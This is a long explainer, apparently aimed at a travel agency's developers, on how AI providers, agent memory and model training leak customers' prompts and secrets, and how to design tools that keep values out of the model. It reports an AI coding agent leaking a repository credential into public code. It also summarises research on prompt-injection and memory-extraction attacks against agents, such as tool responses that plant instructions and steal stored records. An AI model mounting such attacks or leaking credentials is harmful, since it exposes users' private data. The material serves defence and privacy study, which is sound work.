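For software testing, Together AI collected samples of prompts sent to its hosted models in June and July and stored them in a private repository (*Security event*, 2026). An AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository into public code, and an intruder used it to download the samples (Faisal, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, 2026). Most of the samples came from four days, and they included five of the researchers' decoy credentials. A customer who had asked only about abuse logs and chat history would not have learned of this collection.

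Phala, another host, reported that an attacker took over one of its servers and could read requests as the server processed them. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, this affected one DeepSeek model reached through OpenRouter from October 21 to November 8. Phala sells confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep a host from reading its customers' prompts, but this server lacked the full protections.

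### Resellers and a Chinese lab

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. One marketplace for AI computing sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, and some sellers offered models cheaply and logged the prompts they received. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand to log in to Dragos's test servers. The same person also tried several of the AWS keys. Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, whose operator had been forwarding some traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator says this has stopped.

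The third group of findings concerns a Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. Prompts sent to American hosts of the lab's models also triggered these automated visits, so choosing an American host did not keep the prompts away from the lab.

Dragos's report did not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, says Dragos identified it as MiniMax. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026) attributes the visits only to unidentified parties. MiniMax has admitted part of the reported activity. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the company said on November 24 that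 a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some. Some of those requests were marked for zero retention. MiniMax says it has deleted the links, disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed, and found no sign that other content had reached outsiders.

That explanation covers the automated visits, but people also opened at least one link. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and so concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. The full link could also have come from a log of extracted links like the one MiniMax describes, and employees investigating Dragos's complaint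 would have had an innocent reason to share it. Either way, at least part of the prompt was stored for more than three weeks.

According to 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, OpenRouter warned users by email that visitors had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests. These delays also suggest that the prompts were stored. The host Novita separately disclosed that a routing error had sent some customers' requests to MiniMax's own service. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

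### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter, a router that gives customers access to many hosts through one API, says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that on November 22 it removed three providers, withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. The 125 include some that the researchers flagged and others that OpenRouter removed as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of proven violations. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

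OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method for continuous use, checking whether providers forward requests to third parties, and requiring validation before it restores an endpoint's status. As of December 1, it had not named the three providers it removed. Miller (2026) says in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, citing a social media post. Nothing published shows that these three removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached.

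OpenRouter's customers can restrict which providers receive their requests. Setting `provider.zdr` to true limits a request to endpoints with zero-retention status, and changing `provider.data_collection` from its default of "allow" to "deny" excludes providers that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings is weaker, because it still permits providers that store prompts without training on them. All of these settings depend on OpenRouter's information about its providers, which was wrong or doubtful for some of the 125 endpoints.

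Dragos recommends that customers choose the upstream providers themselves, check that the privacy settings change the route, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Every company on the route can read the whole prompt, and a privacy flag binds only the first one. Sending requests straight to the company that runs the model removes the intermediaries, but that company could still have a breach. Running a model on the agency's own computer removes the provider too. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks a local model makes sense for most teams only when the work is their most sensitive.

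The study implicates some companies that host models, some marketplace resellers, at least one router, one Chinese lab, and hosts whose requests reached that lab. It also found that large American providers revisited links after a request. One kept revisiting a link for more than two months after a single request to its search endpoint, which shows that it kept the link but not that anyone stole the prompt. The findings can't be used to estimate a leak rate for the industry, because the two million prompts were not a sample of ordinary traffic. They also don't show that every host leaks, or that the providers without hits are safe.

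### The Cursor incident

The Cursor incident began with stored data that a customer of a hosting company had shared with it. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, 2026, gives this sequence:

1. Cursor gave Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it, an access key to a storage bucket. The bucket held traces of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training.
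2. Fireworks exposed the key. An attacker obtained it and copied data from the bucket. The key allowed only reading, which was all the attacker needed.
3. A few of the traces contained credentials that nobody had redacted. The attacker used them to enter some of the online tools that Cursor's staff rely on.
4. Those tools gave access to archived source code, customer support data, emails, usage figures and summaries of some agent conversations. They also held credentials that users had sent to the support team.
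5. With a credential from this internal data, the attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace on October 29.
6. Cursor removed the copies after about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users had requested the affected versions that day and may have received one.

The altered extension tried to install a back door that would let the attacker log in to the user's computer remotely. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that errors in the code and missing administrator rights limited the attempt on most Windows and Mac machines. Removing the extension doesn't remove the back door, so affected users have to clean the machine and replace the credentials on it. The attack did not involve Anthropic's systems or its genuine extension.

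Cursor says the traces in the bucket came from fewer than 0.05% of users, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. It gives no totals. Even so, a few working credentials let the attacker move from an old archive into current systems. Cursor doesn't explain whose credentials opened its internal tools, but they may have come from its own employees' agent sessions.

Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps a user's sessions out of training data, protected prompts and code. The exposed traces came only from sessions without it. The zero-retention prompts, by contrast, were stolen. A setting that prevents storage protects against later theft of the archive, but not against an intruder who reads live traffic. Privacy Mode also didn't protect against the malicious extension, and it could not remove a password that a user had emailed to support.

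The investigation found no exposure of live requests, customers' code repositories or Cursor's official updates. Cursor has since moved its model traffic away from Fireworks, replaced all the credentials in use on its internal systems and added scans for secrets in its stored data. If it had run those scans before storing data in the bucket, or replaced the 2025 credentials sooner, the attacker might have reached only the traces.

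### Questions for a provider

A travel agency choosing a provider can ask it these questions in writing. The right-hand column shows how far the agency can check the answers without access to the provider's systems.

| Question | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Which companies receive our prompts, including hosts, resellers and suppliers? | Partly. Route tracing can reveal an undisclosed company, but can miss one that leaves no sign |
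| What do you store by default, and which features store more? | Partly. The customer can list stored files and try to retrieve old responses, but can't see internal logs |
| Does zero retention cover our account and every feature we use? | Mostly. The contract and the list of eligible features show the promise, though not whether the provider keeps it |
| What would make you keep data longer? | The written exceptions only. The customer may never learn of a court order or a misuse flag |
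| Do you keep samples for testing or training, and who else can read them? | Hardly at all. An independent audit may help if it covers those datasets |
| Do you remove credentials before you store or share traces? | Only failures. A planted secret that somebody uses proves that one got through |
| Do you open links that appear in prompts? | Often. A unique link to the customer's own server records each visit |
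| How soon will you tell us about a breach? | The contractual deadline, and the provider's record in earlier incidents |

The agency can answer few of these questions from a general security certificate. Auditors usually examine a defined set of systems and controls, so the agency should ask whether the audit covered the API it will use, the abuse logs and any datasets that the provider shares with suppliers. The provider's answer about breaches may also be incomplete, whatever the contract requires, because the provider can't report a theft it hasn't noticed.

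The agency can check in minutes whether OpenAI's storage setting works by sending a request with storage turned off and then trying to fetch the response by its identifier. If the service returns the response, the setting isn't working. If it returns an error, the response isn't in the store that customers can reach, but a copy may still be in the abuse logs for 30 days.

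## Checking what outlives the session in agent memory and model weights

An agent may bring up a traveller's passport number months after the booking because the harness saved it in the agent's memory, a store of text outside the model, and put it back into the context. It may also do so because someone trained a model on the old transcript, which can leave the number in the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine what it writes. People often confuse the two, for example when they say that a chatbot "learned" their address because it recalled an earlier chat, but only training changes the weights. An operator can search and edit a memory store, but can't look up a passport number in a model's weights and has no dependable way to remove one.

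### From one session into the next

Agents use several kinds of memory, and one product may combine them all.

| Store | What it holds | When it returns to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Session summary | A short version of a long transcript | As soon as the harness drops the old messages |
| Notes | Facts and instructions that the model wrote down for later | At the start of the next session |
| User profile | Facts about a person, merged from many sessions | Often with every request |
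| Search index | Saved texts and their embeddings | When a new message resembles a saved one |
| Past tasks | Earlier requests and the agent's solutions | When a new task resembles an old one |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that software can find similar texts. Attackers can often reconstruct much of the original text from its embedding, so the embedding doesn't hide the text.

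The passport number could travel through these stores as follows:

1. In January, the model writes the number into the `passport_number` argument of a flight booking.
2. The session grows long. The harness has the model summarise it, and the summary includes the number in case a later step needs it.
3. When the session ends, the memory software asks a model to extract lasting facts. It saves "Passport number P0000000" in the customer's profile.
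4. In March, the customer asks the agent to tell a Toronto hotel about a late arrival. The harness adds the profile to the context.
5. The model writes a thorough email to the hotel and includes the passport number, which nobody asked for.

Researchers have tested most of these steps separately. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested the summary step by running Claude Code with a set of banking tools and filling the context until the harness summarised it automatically. In 19 of 20 sessions, the summary kept an account number that the researchers had planted, even though the model had recorded the number as part of an instruction it had declined to follow. An operator therefore can't count on a summary to drop a value just because the agent no longer needs it.

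*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten very long conversations. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote summaries and extracted facts from each session, as commercial memory software does. It copied 60 of the 71 secrets word for word.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes personal agents that routinely write notes to disk and reload them when the next conversation starts.

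### Leaks in ordinary tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how often a model puts a stored fact where it doesn't belong. It uses ten invented people, each with about 147 personal details and about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a loan officer. For each task, the model receives all of that person's details. A detail that one task needs may be inappropriate in another, so the researchers labelled every combination of detail and task and kept only the clear cases.

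Their main measure is the share of sensitive details that a model reveals at least once in a task where it should withhold them. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of these details after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, its share rose to 25.1%. Over five runs, GPT-4o revealed 14.8% and Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1%. The leaks included a message to a landlord that mentioned a suspended nursing licence and one to an emergency room that mentioned a withheld bonus.

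The total grows because every message is another chance to leak. If each message independently has probability p of revealing a detail, the chance of at least one leak in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose an agent includes the passport number in 1% of the emails that don't need it. The chance of at least one leak is 33% after 40 such emails and 87% after 200. A tester who reads ten emails would probably see no leak.

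When told to share the absolute minimum, GPT-5 revealed fewer sensitive details but also left out more of the necessary ones. Of two versions of Qwen-3 30B, the one that reasoned before answering leaked less and was about as complete as the other.

The benchmark provides only limited evidence about the travel agency. The models it tested are more than a year old. They received every stored detail at once, whereas many harnesses retrieve only a few, and they wrote single messages without tools. GPT-5 also produced the labels, which may have favoured it when it was tested. Changing the model can improve or worsen the result. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark to show that harmless-looking fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) can make a model worse at judging which memories to share.

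Some sensitive facts don't appear in any single memory. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 cases in which a model can work out such a fact only by combining several sessions. In one case, a session explains that a scheme with a harmless name is for people behind on their rent. Other sessions connect the user to the scheme and give a payment date. Later the user asks the agent to tell a letting office about a change of date, and the message doesn't need to mention arrears.

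The researchers tested six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it not to volunteer private facts. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model still stated the complete fact in at least two of three attempts. The figure was 22.9% when it received the full conversations instead of retrieved memories. The memory systems probably exposed less because they passed on only part of the conversations. A filter that checks each memory as the agent saves it would not stop these leaks, since each entry looks harmless.

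An agent can also reveal a fact by what it clicks. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents that learned something private on one website and then completed a task on another. The second site offered options for particular groups, such as members of a certain union, and a general option that worked equally well. The user had forbidden the agents to share personal details, but agents that knew the private fact chose the matching option in 61.1% of sessions. Agents that had written a reminder in their notes not to disclose the fact still disclosed it 56.7% of the time.

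The test used websites built to offer revealing choices, so ordinary sites would probably produce fewer such leaks. Each test also ran within a single session. But an agent that remembers the traveller's knee surgery could still reveal it by picking a hotel's "recovering from an operation" package, without writing a medical word.

### Attacks on stored memory

Other people can also try to extract memories. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested two agents that reuse past requests as examples for new ones. One answered clinicians' questions about health records, and the other shopped online. Each ran on GPT-4o and had 200 past requests in memory. The attacker could only send messages to the agent.

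Each attack prompt had two parts. The first claimed that the earlier examples had been lost and asked for them. The second specified an output that suited the agent's normal work, such as typing the examples into the shop's search box. With 30 prompts, the attack recovered 50 of the 200 requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Without the second part, it recovered 36 and 6.

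These totals understate how readily the model complied. The harness retrieved only four records per prompt in the health agent and three in the shopping agent, and many prompts retrieved the same ones. As a result, 55 different records reached the context in the health agent and 27 in the shopping agent, and the attack extracted nearly all of them. When the researchers changed the health agent to search by meaning instead of spelling, the same number of prompts recovered 20 requests, down from 50.

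Giving every customer a separate memory would stop one customer from asking for another's records, but it does not stop a malicious tool that a customer's own agent uses. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack in which the tool's responses plant an instruction in the agent's short-term memory and then steer its searches through the user's long-term memory. The attack extracted 47% of the stored records with 20 triggers, and 80% with no limit on the number of triggers. The stolen memories leave through the arguments of tool calls, as the survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) points out. In the travel agency's case, a compromised currency converter could obtain passport numbers that the agent has no reason to send it.

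### Why deleting a chat isn't enough

Deleting the January chat does not remove the passport number from the customer's profile entry, which is a separate record. Deleting a saved memory can also leave the same fact in the chat history. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot agreed, but later mentioned the fact again because it was still in the chat history. ChatGPT also repeated a fact after a request to forget it.

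Gemini lets users delete individual messages, but this did not solve the problem either. When Ohrimenko deleted the messages that named the user's city, Paris, later replies still revealed it. She therefore proposes that the system also delete everything the model wrote with a deleted message in its context, then everything it wrote with those texts in its context, and so on. This removes some harmless text, since a model doesn't use everything it reads, but a search for "Paris" would miss some indirect references.

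Ameur and colleagues measured the effect of such a rule. They asked for the 71 secrets they had planted to be deleted, then gave an attacker every file and every current encryption key. They counted the attack as successful if the attacker found the exact secret, identified it from an embedding, or found a derived memory that revealed its topic.

| Method of deletion | Secrets the attacker recovered, out of 71 |
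|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion from the database | 70 |
| Encrypting each item with its own key and destroying that key | 67 |
| Linera, the researchers' system | 0 |

Ordinary deletion fails partly because databases leave deleted rows in free space until something overwrites them. Destroying the original message's encryption key makes those rows unreadable, but the summaries and facts derived from the message have their own keys. In Linera, each memory's key depends on the keys to everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying one message's key therefore makes every memory derived from it, directly or indirectly, unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them first.

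Linera also destroys memories that had nothing to do with the secret. If a model wrote a memory after seeing f messages, and users delete a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. A memory based on 100 messages has only a 37% chance of surviving if users delete 1% of all messages. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it wrote facts from four messages at a time. The agency could therefore make deletion far less destructive by basing each memory on only a few messages, whatever software it uses. Proper deletion matters even more for these small memories, because the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets into them, compared with 60 into summaries of whole sessions.

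Even Linera, a research prototype, can't remove a passport number that the customer repeated in another message or that somebody copied before the deletion. While connecting Linera to mem0, a popular open-source memory layer, Ameur and colleagues found that mem0's delete function writes the memory's old text into a history table.

Asking the agent to forget also works badly. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 135 requests to forget something into long conversations. They checked whether six memory systems stored the information in the first place, removed it on request, kept unrelated memories, learned a similar fact afterwards, and resisted simple tricks to recover the deleted information. No system passed every check for more than 1.5% of the requests, or about two of the 135. Passing every check is a demanding standard, but the failures were serious.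 Systems either left the information open to simple attacks or deleted far more than the user had asked.

Having a model find and delete remaining traces of a secret helps only partly. In *MemCut* (2026), a benchmark of 456 secrets, a model chose ten more messages to delete after the original disclosure was removed, but 39% to 76% of the secrets could still be worked out from what remained. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that many memory systems lower the ranking of old records instead of deleting them, so the right question can still retrieve them.

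The travel agency can check its own system by extending the search with fake values. After a test booking, it should end the session, allow time for any background summarising, and search every store in the table above for the fake passport number. It should then start a new session with an unrelated task and inspect everything the harness sends to the model, not just the reply. Finally, it should delete the chat as a customer would and repeat both checks. If the number is still there, the agency can't truthfully tell customers that deleting a chat deletes their data. Some memory systems described in *DP-MemView* (2026) save a stand-in for the value, which leaves much less to delete.

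### Measuring what a model has memorized

Memorization is a model's storing of specific training text in its weights, so that it can later reproduce it. It is hard to measure by asking the model for the text, because a failed attempt may only mean that the question was wrong. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced a more sensitive measure in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), which appeared at a security conference in 2019. They put canaries into training data and checked how likely the trained model considered them compared with other possible values. The result is the canary's exposure:

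exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the true secret)

The rank is the secret's position in the model's ordering of all possible values from most to least likely. A nine-digit number has one billion possible values, and log2 of one billion is about 29.9. If the model ranks the true number first, log2(1) is zero and the exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 it is about 20 bits. A model that was not trained on the number would typically rank it near the middle, which gives about 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker would need when following the model's order.

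Exposure can serve as an early warning of memorization, and Google's developers used it to test Smart Compose, which suggests text in emails. *The Secret Sharer* also found that models memorize rare details while they are still getting better at their task, so the usual ways of avoiding overtraining don't prevent memorization.

A high exposure score doesn't prove that anyone can extract the secret. The top-ranked number among a billion may still be so unlikely that the model never writes it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) compared the exposure of canaries that the models later reproduced with the exposure of canaries that the models didn't. In a random pair with one of each, the reproduced canary had the higher exposure about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores from different tests may not be comparable,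 because the maximum depends on the number of candidates. A four-digit code has only 10,000 candidates, so it scores just 13.3 bits even when perfectly memorized.

### Repetition, size and what the model could copy

Noor and colleagues also measured how often a secret must appear before an attacker can extract it. They fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples plus email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared 1 to 50 times. The attacker knew the text just before each value and asked the model to complete that text.

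One run used the same 50 values at every repetition count. Gemma-2-2B reproduced none of them when each appeared once in the training data, 36% at five copies, 90% at ten and 98% at 50. Other models needed more copies. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 64% at ten copies, while Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none at ten and 62% at 50. Training made three passes over the data, so even a value that appeared once was used three times.

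Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds random noise, reduced successful extractions to zero in 9,600 attempts. It also lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama-3.2-1B.

These models have one or two billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that larger models generally memorize more. The same review mentions attacks that bypassed the safeguards of deployed commercial models and extracted training text, so refusal training doesn't reliably stop models from revealing memorized text.

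Repeating a secret in training may cause little memorization if the model can copy the secret from the prompt. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write replies that contained secret codes. They left the code visible in the user's message in some runs and blacked it out in others. With the code visible, the open model GPT-OSS-20B learned to copy it and memorized almost nothing, and median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 repetitions. With the code hidden, the model had to memorize it, and median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits after 16 repetitions.

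Partly redacting agent transcripts may therefore make a model trained on them more likely to memorize a secret. When a customer types a card number and the model copies it into a tool call, the example resembles the harmless version of the experiment. If a filter removes the number from the customer's message but misses it in the tool argument, the example resembles the version that models memorized. The researchers didn't test tool calls, but the safe course is to remove a value everywhere or drop the example. Their result also depends on training the model only to predict replies. A model also trained to predict the customer's messages has nothing to copy from when the number first appears.

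### Will a secret typed once surface in a later model?

For a model to output a secret from a past conversation it was trained on, somebody must have used the conversation for training, the secret must have got through any filtering, the model must have memorized it, and somebody must then find a prompt that brings it out. Warnings about chatbots often suggest that secrets will leak this way.

Whether a company trains on user data depends mostly on the account type. As the Cursor traces showed, companies keep agent transcripts for training, sometimes with working credentials still in them.

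Public web data provides much more evidence of secrets in potential training material. Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data* describes a scan that found 11,908 live secrets in 2.67 billion web pages. The pages came from the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that many AI developers use. Tech.co's *Amazon and MailChimp Login Details Found in AI Training Data* reports that these secrets appeared on 2.76 million pages and that 63% of the secrets were on more than one page. The average is about 230 pages per secret, though a few very common secrets may account for most of the total.

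The headline overstates what the scan found. The scan found live secrets in a common source of training data, often many times over, but did not test whether any model memorized one or would output it. Truffle Security had no access to DeepSeek's own training set, and developers usually filter web archives and remove duplicates before training. The secrets came from web pages, not private chats.

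Memorization is the least supported part of the warning. In Noor and colleagues' tests, extraction after a single copy was at or near zero. Schwarzschild and colleagues found some evidence that a model can memorize from a single copy. In one of their image-reading models, a code that appeared once, hidden from the input, had a median exposure of 7 bits when the training data also included other, more frequent codes, which ranks it about 157th of 20,000 candidates. After two appearances, the typical code ranked first. But the training set had only 10,000 examples, and a single line is a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data.

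A card number that a user types once may also be stored many times. The harness in the earlier 40-call example sent the same number 37 times. If a company saved each request as a separate training example and didn't remove duplicates, its training data could contain dozens of copies.

An attacker needs the right prompt to extract even a memorized secret. Noor and colleagues gave their attacker the exact words that came before each value, which a stranger would rarely know from someone's private chat. The attacker would also have to tell a real passport number from one the model had made up. The agency may have replaced an API key before a model trained on it comes out, but a passport number can stay valid for ten years.

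None of these studies traces a secret from one person's chat to the output of a public model. The evidence suggests this is possible but unlikely for a value that appears once. The risk is much higher if the travel agency fine-tunes a model on its own bookings, because the dataset would be small, a frequent traveller's passport number might appear in 10 or 20 transcripts, and every employee would know the wording of the form that comes before the number.

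## Deciding which values the model needs to see

The travel agency can avoid much of the finding and deleting of copies if its developers decide in advance which values the model has to read, and keep the rest out of the context. They need to decide field by field, because a single tool often handles both values the model needs and values it doesn't.

### Five questions for each field

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, offer a precise starting point. They call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data turn out to be. The same test works for a single field. Let T(v) be the set of call sequences that complete the task when the field has the value v. The model can do the task without seeing the field if at least one sequence belongs to T(v) for every possible v:

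⋂ T(v) ≠ ∅

A call that books a flight for `traveller_1` is correct whatever their passport number is, but the right seat depends on their medical need.

For a value that already exists, a developer can ask the first four questions below in order and stop at the first yes. The fifth question applies to values that don't exist yet.

1. Use: does the model only have to start an action that uses the value? If so, the tool needs no parameter for it, and code outside the model adds the value.
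2. Route: does the model have to choose which stored value goes where? If so, it gets a handle, a name such as `card_1` that stands for the value and reveals nothing about it.
3. Check: does the next step depend on a comparison that code can make? If so, code makes it and returns yes or no, or one of a few fixed answers.
4. Reason: does the right action depend on the content in ways that nobody can write down as a rule? If so, the model may read the value, in the most general form that still works and only for the task that needs it.
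5. Create: does somebody have to make the value? If it should be random, a generator behind a tool makes it. If it should carry meaning, like the text of an email, the model writes it.

The table applies these questions to the trip, with an age limit at the hotel and a new hotel account added.

| Value | Class | What the model handles | What code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline API key | Use | Nothing | Adds the key to the request |
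| Card number | Route | `card_1` | Looks up the card and submits the payment |
| Passport number | Route | `traveller_1` | Looks up the number and sends it to the airline |
| Hotel's age limit | Check | Yes or no | Compares the birth date with the limit |
| Medical need | Reason | "Cannot bend left knee", or just "extra legroom" | Sends the airline the seat type without the reason |
| Password for the hotel account | Create | `hotel_login_1` | Generates, stores and submits the password |

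A value can belong to different classes in different tools. For example, a passport's expiry date needs only a check when a tool is confirming that the passport will still be valid on the return flight.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, labels data with its type because a yes-or-no value carries at most one bit, while free text has no such limit. The bits add up if the model can ask repeatedly. Suppose a tool reports whether a traveller was born before any date the model chooses. A century has about 36,500 days, and each answer can halve the remaining dates, so 16 questions are enough to find the exact birth date. The code should therefore take the age limit from the hotel's rules and not from the model.

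Developers should classify the fields themselves, because models are poor judges of what they need. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) took 315 real chat messages, each with at least three personal details. For each message, they searched for the version that revealed the least while still producing an answer GPT-4o judged acceptable. They could keep a detail, remove it, or make it vaguer (changing "New York" to "a city in the U.S."). They then asked nine models to predict the best choice for each detail. The models tended to choose vaguer wording even when the detail could have been removed, so they shared too much.

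### Taking values out of the argument list

OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. Its example is a refund tool, `submit_refund()`, which has no parameters because the code has the order number from an earlier menu. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but supplying the value in code also keeps it out of the model's output.

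The careless version of the booking tool has this definition, in OpenAI's format:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "book_flight",
  "description": "Book a flight.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "api_key": {"type": "string"},
      "from": {"type": "string"},
      "to": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string"},
      "card_number": {"type": "string"},
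      "passport_number": {"type": "string"},
      "seat_request": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["api_key", "from", "to", "date",
      "card_number", "passport_number", "seat_request"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

After the redesign, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "book_flight",
  "description": "Book a flight for the signed-in customer.",
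  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": {"type": "string"},
      "to": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string"},
      "traveller": {"type": "string",
        "enum": ["traveller_1", "traveller_2"]},
      "card": {"type": "string", "enum": ["card_1", "card_2"]},
      "seat": {"type": "string",
        "enum": ["any", "aisle", "legroom", "aisle_legroom"]}
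    },
    "required": ["from", "to", "date", "traveller", "card", "seat"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The API key has no replacement because the model doesn't need to decide anything about it. The card and passport numbers are now handles, which the harness lists separately for each customer. If a customer has one saved card and no companions, the model doesn't need the handles either, so the developer can drop both parameters.

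The last three parameters accept only the listed values, and OpenAI's strict mode makes the model follow the schema. The model therefore can't add a "card_number" field or put the card number in the seat request, as it could in the old free-text field. Developers often add a "notes" parameter for convenience, but that would again give the model a place to put the number.

The code behind the tool now has to identify the customer from the login session, not from anything the model writes, and check that the chosen handles belong to that customer. Otherwise an injected instruction could book a flight with someone else's card. The code also returns only the confirmation number and itinerary, because the airline's full reply may repeat the passport number. The redesign can't protect a card number that the customer has already typed into the chat, so the agency has to collect card numbers another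 way.

### Why a model shouldn't write passwords

People measure a password's strength in bits of entropy. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs, so a 20-bit password takes about a million guesses. A character drawn at random from a set of 70 letters, digits and symbols adds log2(70), or about 6.13 bits, which gives a random 16-character password about 98 bits.

Irregular estimated the actual entropy of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords from the 50 described earlier. More than half began with a capital G, so the first character had about 2.08 bits of entropy. All 16 characters together had about 27 bits, which corresponds to about 134 million guesses. An ordinary computer can make that many in seconds if it has a stolen, weakly protected password file to test them against. For GPT-5.2, Irregular used the probabilities the model assigned to each character. One 20-character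 password should have had more than 120 bits but had about 20, and the model assigned a probability of 99.7% to the password's 15th character.

These averages make the Claude passwords look better than they were. An attacker who tried the most common one first would have been right more than a third of the time.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more varied, did not solve the problem. At Claude's maximum temperature, the same favourite still appeared twice in ten attempts.

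GitGuardian's *The Bot Fingerprint* extended the test to 40 models, with 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique, and 96% of Llama-3.3-70B's contained the same six characters. The GPT-5 family never repeated a password, but its passwords still followed patterns. A model's patterns vary with the set-up, so an attacker would need more than one list of likely guesses. For example, GitGuardian's Claude Opus passwords all began with a lower-case letter, unlike most of Irregular's.

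GitGuardian concludes that passwords written by language models are not a widespread problem. It examined 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026 and classed about 28,000, or 0.08%, as probably written by a model. Schneier (2026) points out in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* that agents acting on their own will be creating accounts, so the problem may grow.

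An agent that can run commands can call a proper random generator, and newer models may do so more reliably than those in the tests. In Irregular's tests, whether the agent ran one depended on small differences in wording. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a generator when asked to "generate" a password, but was prone to making one up when asked to "suggest" one. Even a strong password is exposed if the agent generates it by running `openssl rand` in a shell, because the command's output goes into the transcript.

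The generator therefore belongs inside the tool that opens the account. In outline, using Python's standard `secrets` module:

```python
def create_hotel_account(hotel, traveller):
    password = secrets.token_urlsafe(24)   # 192 random bits
    handle = vault.store(password)
    hotel_site.register(hotel, traveller, password)
    return {"status": "created", "login": handle}
```

The model chooses the hotel and the traveller and gets back a handle it can use to log in later. The code stores the password before registering, so a crash between the two steps doesn't lock the customer out.

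### Payment card and data protection rules

For some values, outside rules make this decision. The clearest case is the card verification code, the three or four digits that websites ask for along with the card number. Requirement 3.3.1 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, forbids businesses that take cards from storing the code after authorization, even in encrypted form. Authorization ends when the merchant receives a response such as an approval or a decline, according to The Art of Service's compliance guide *PCI DSS 4.0 3.3.1*.

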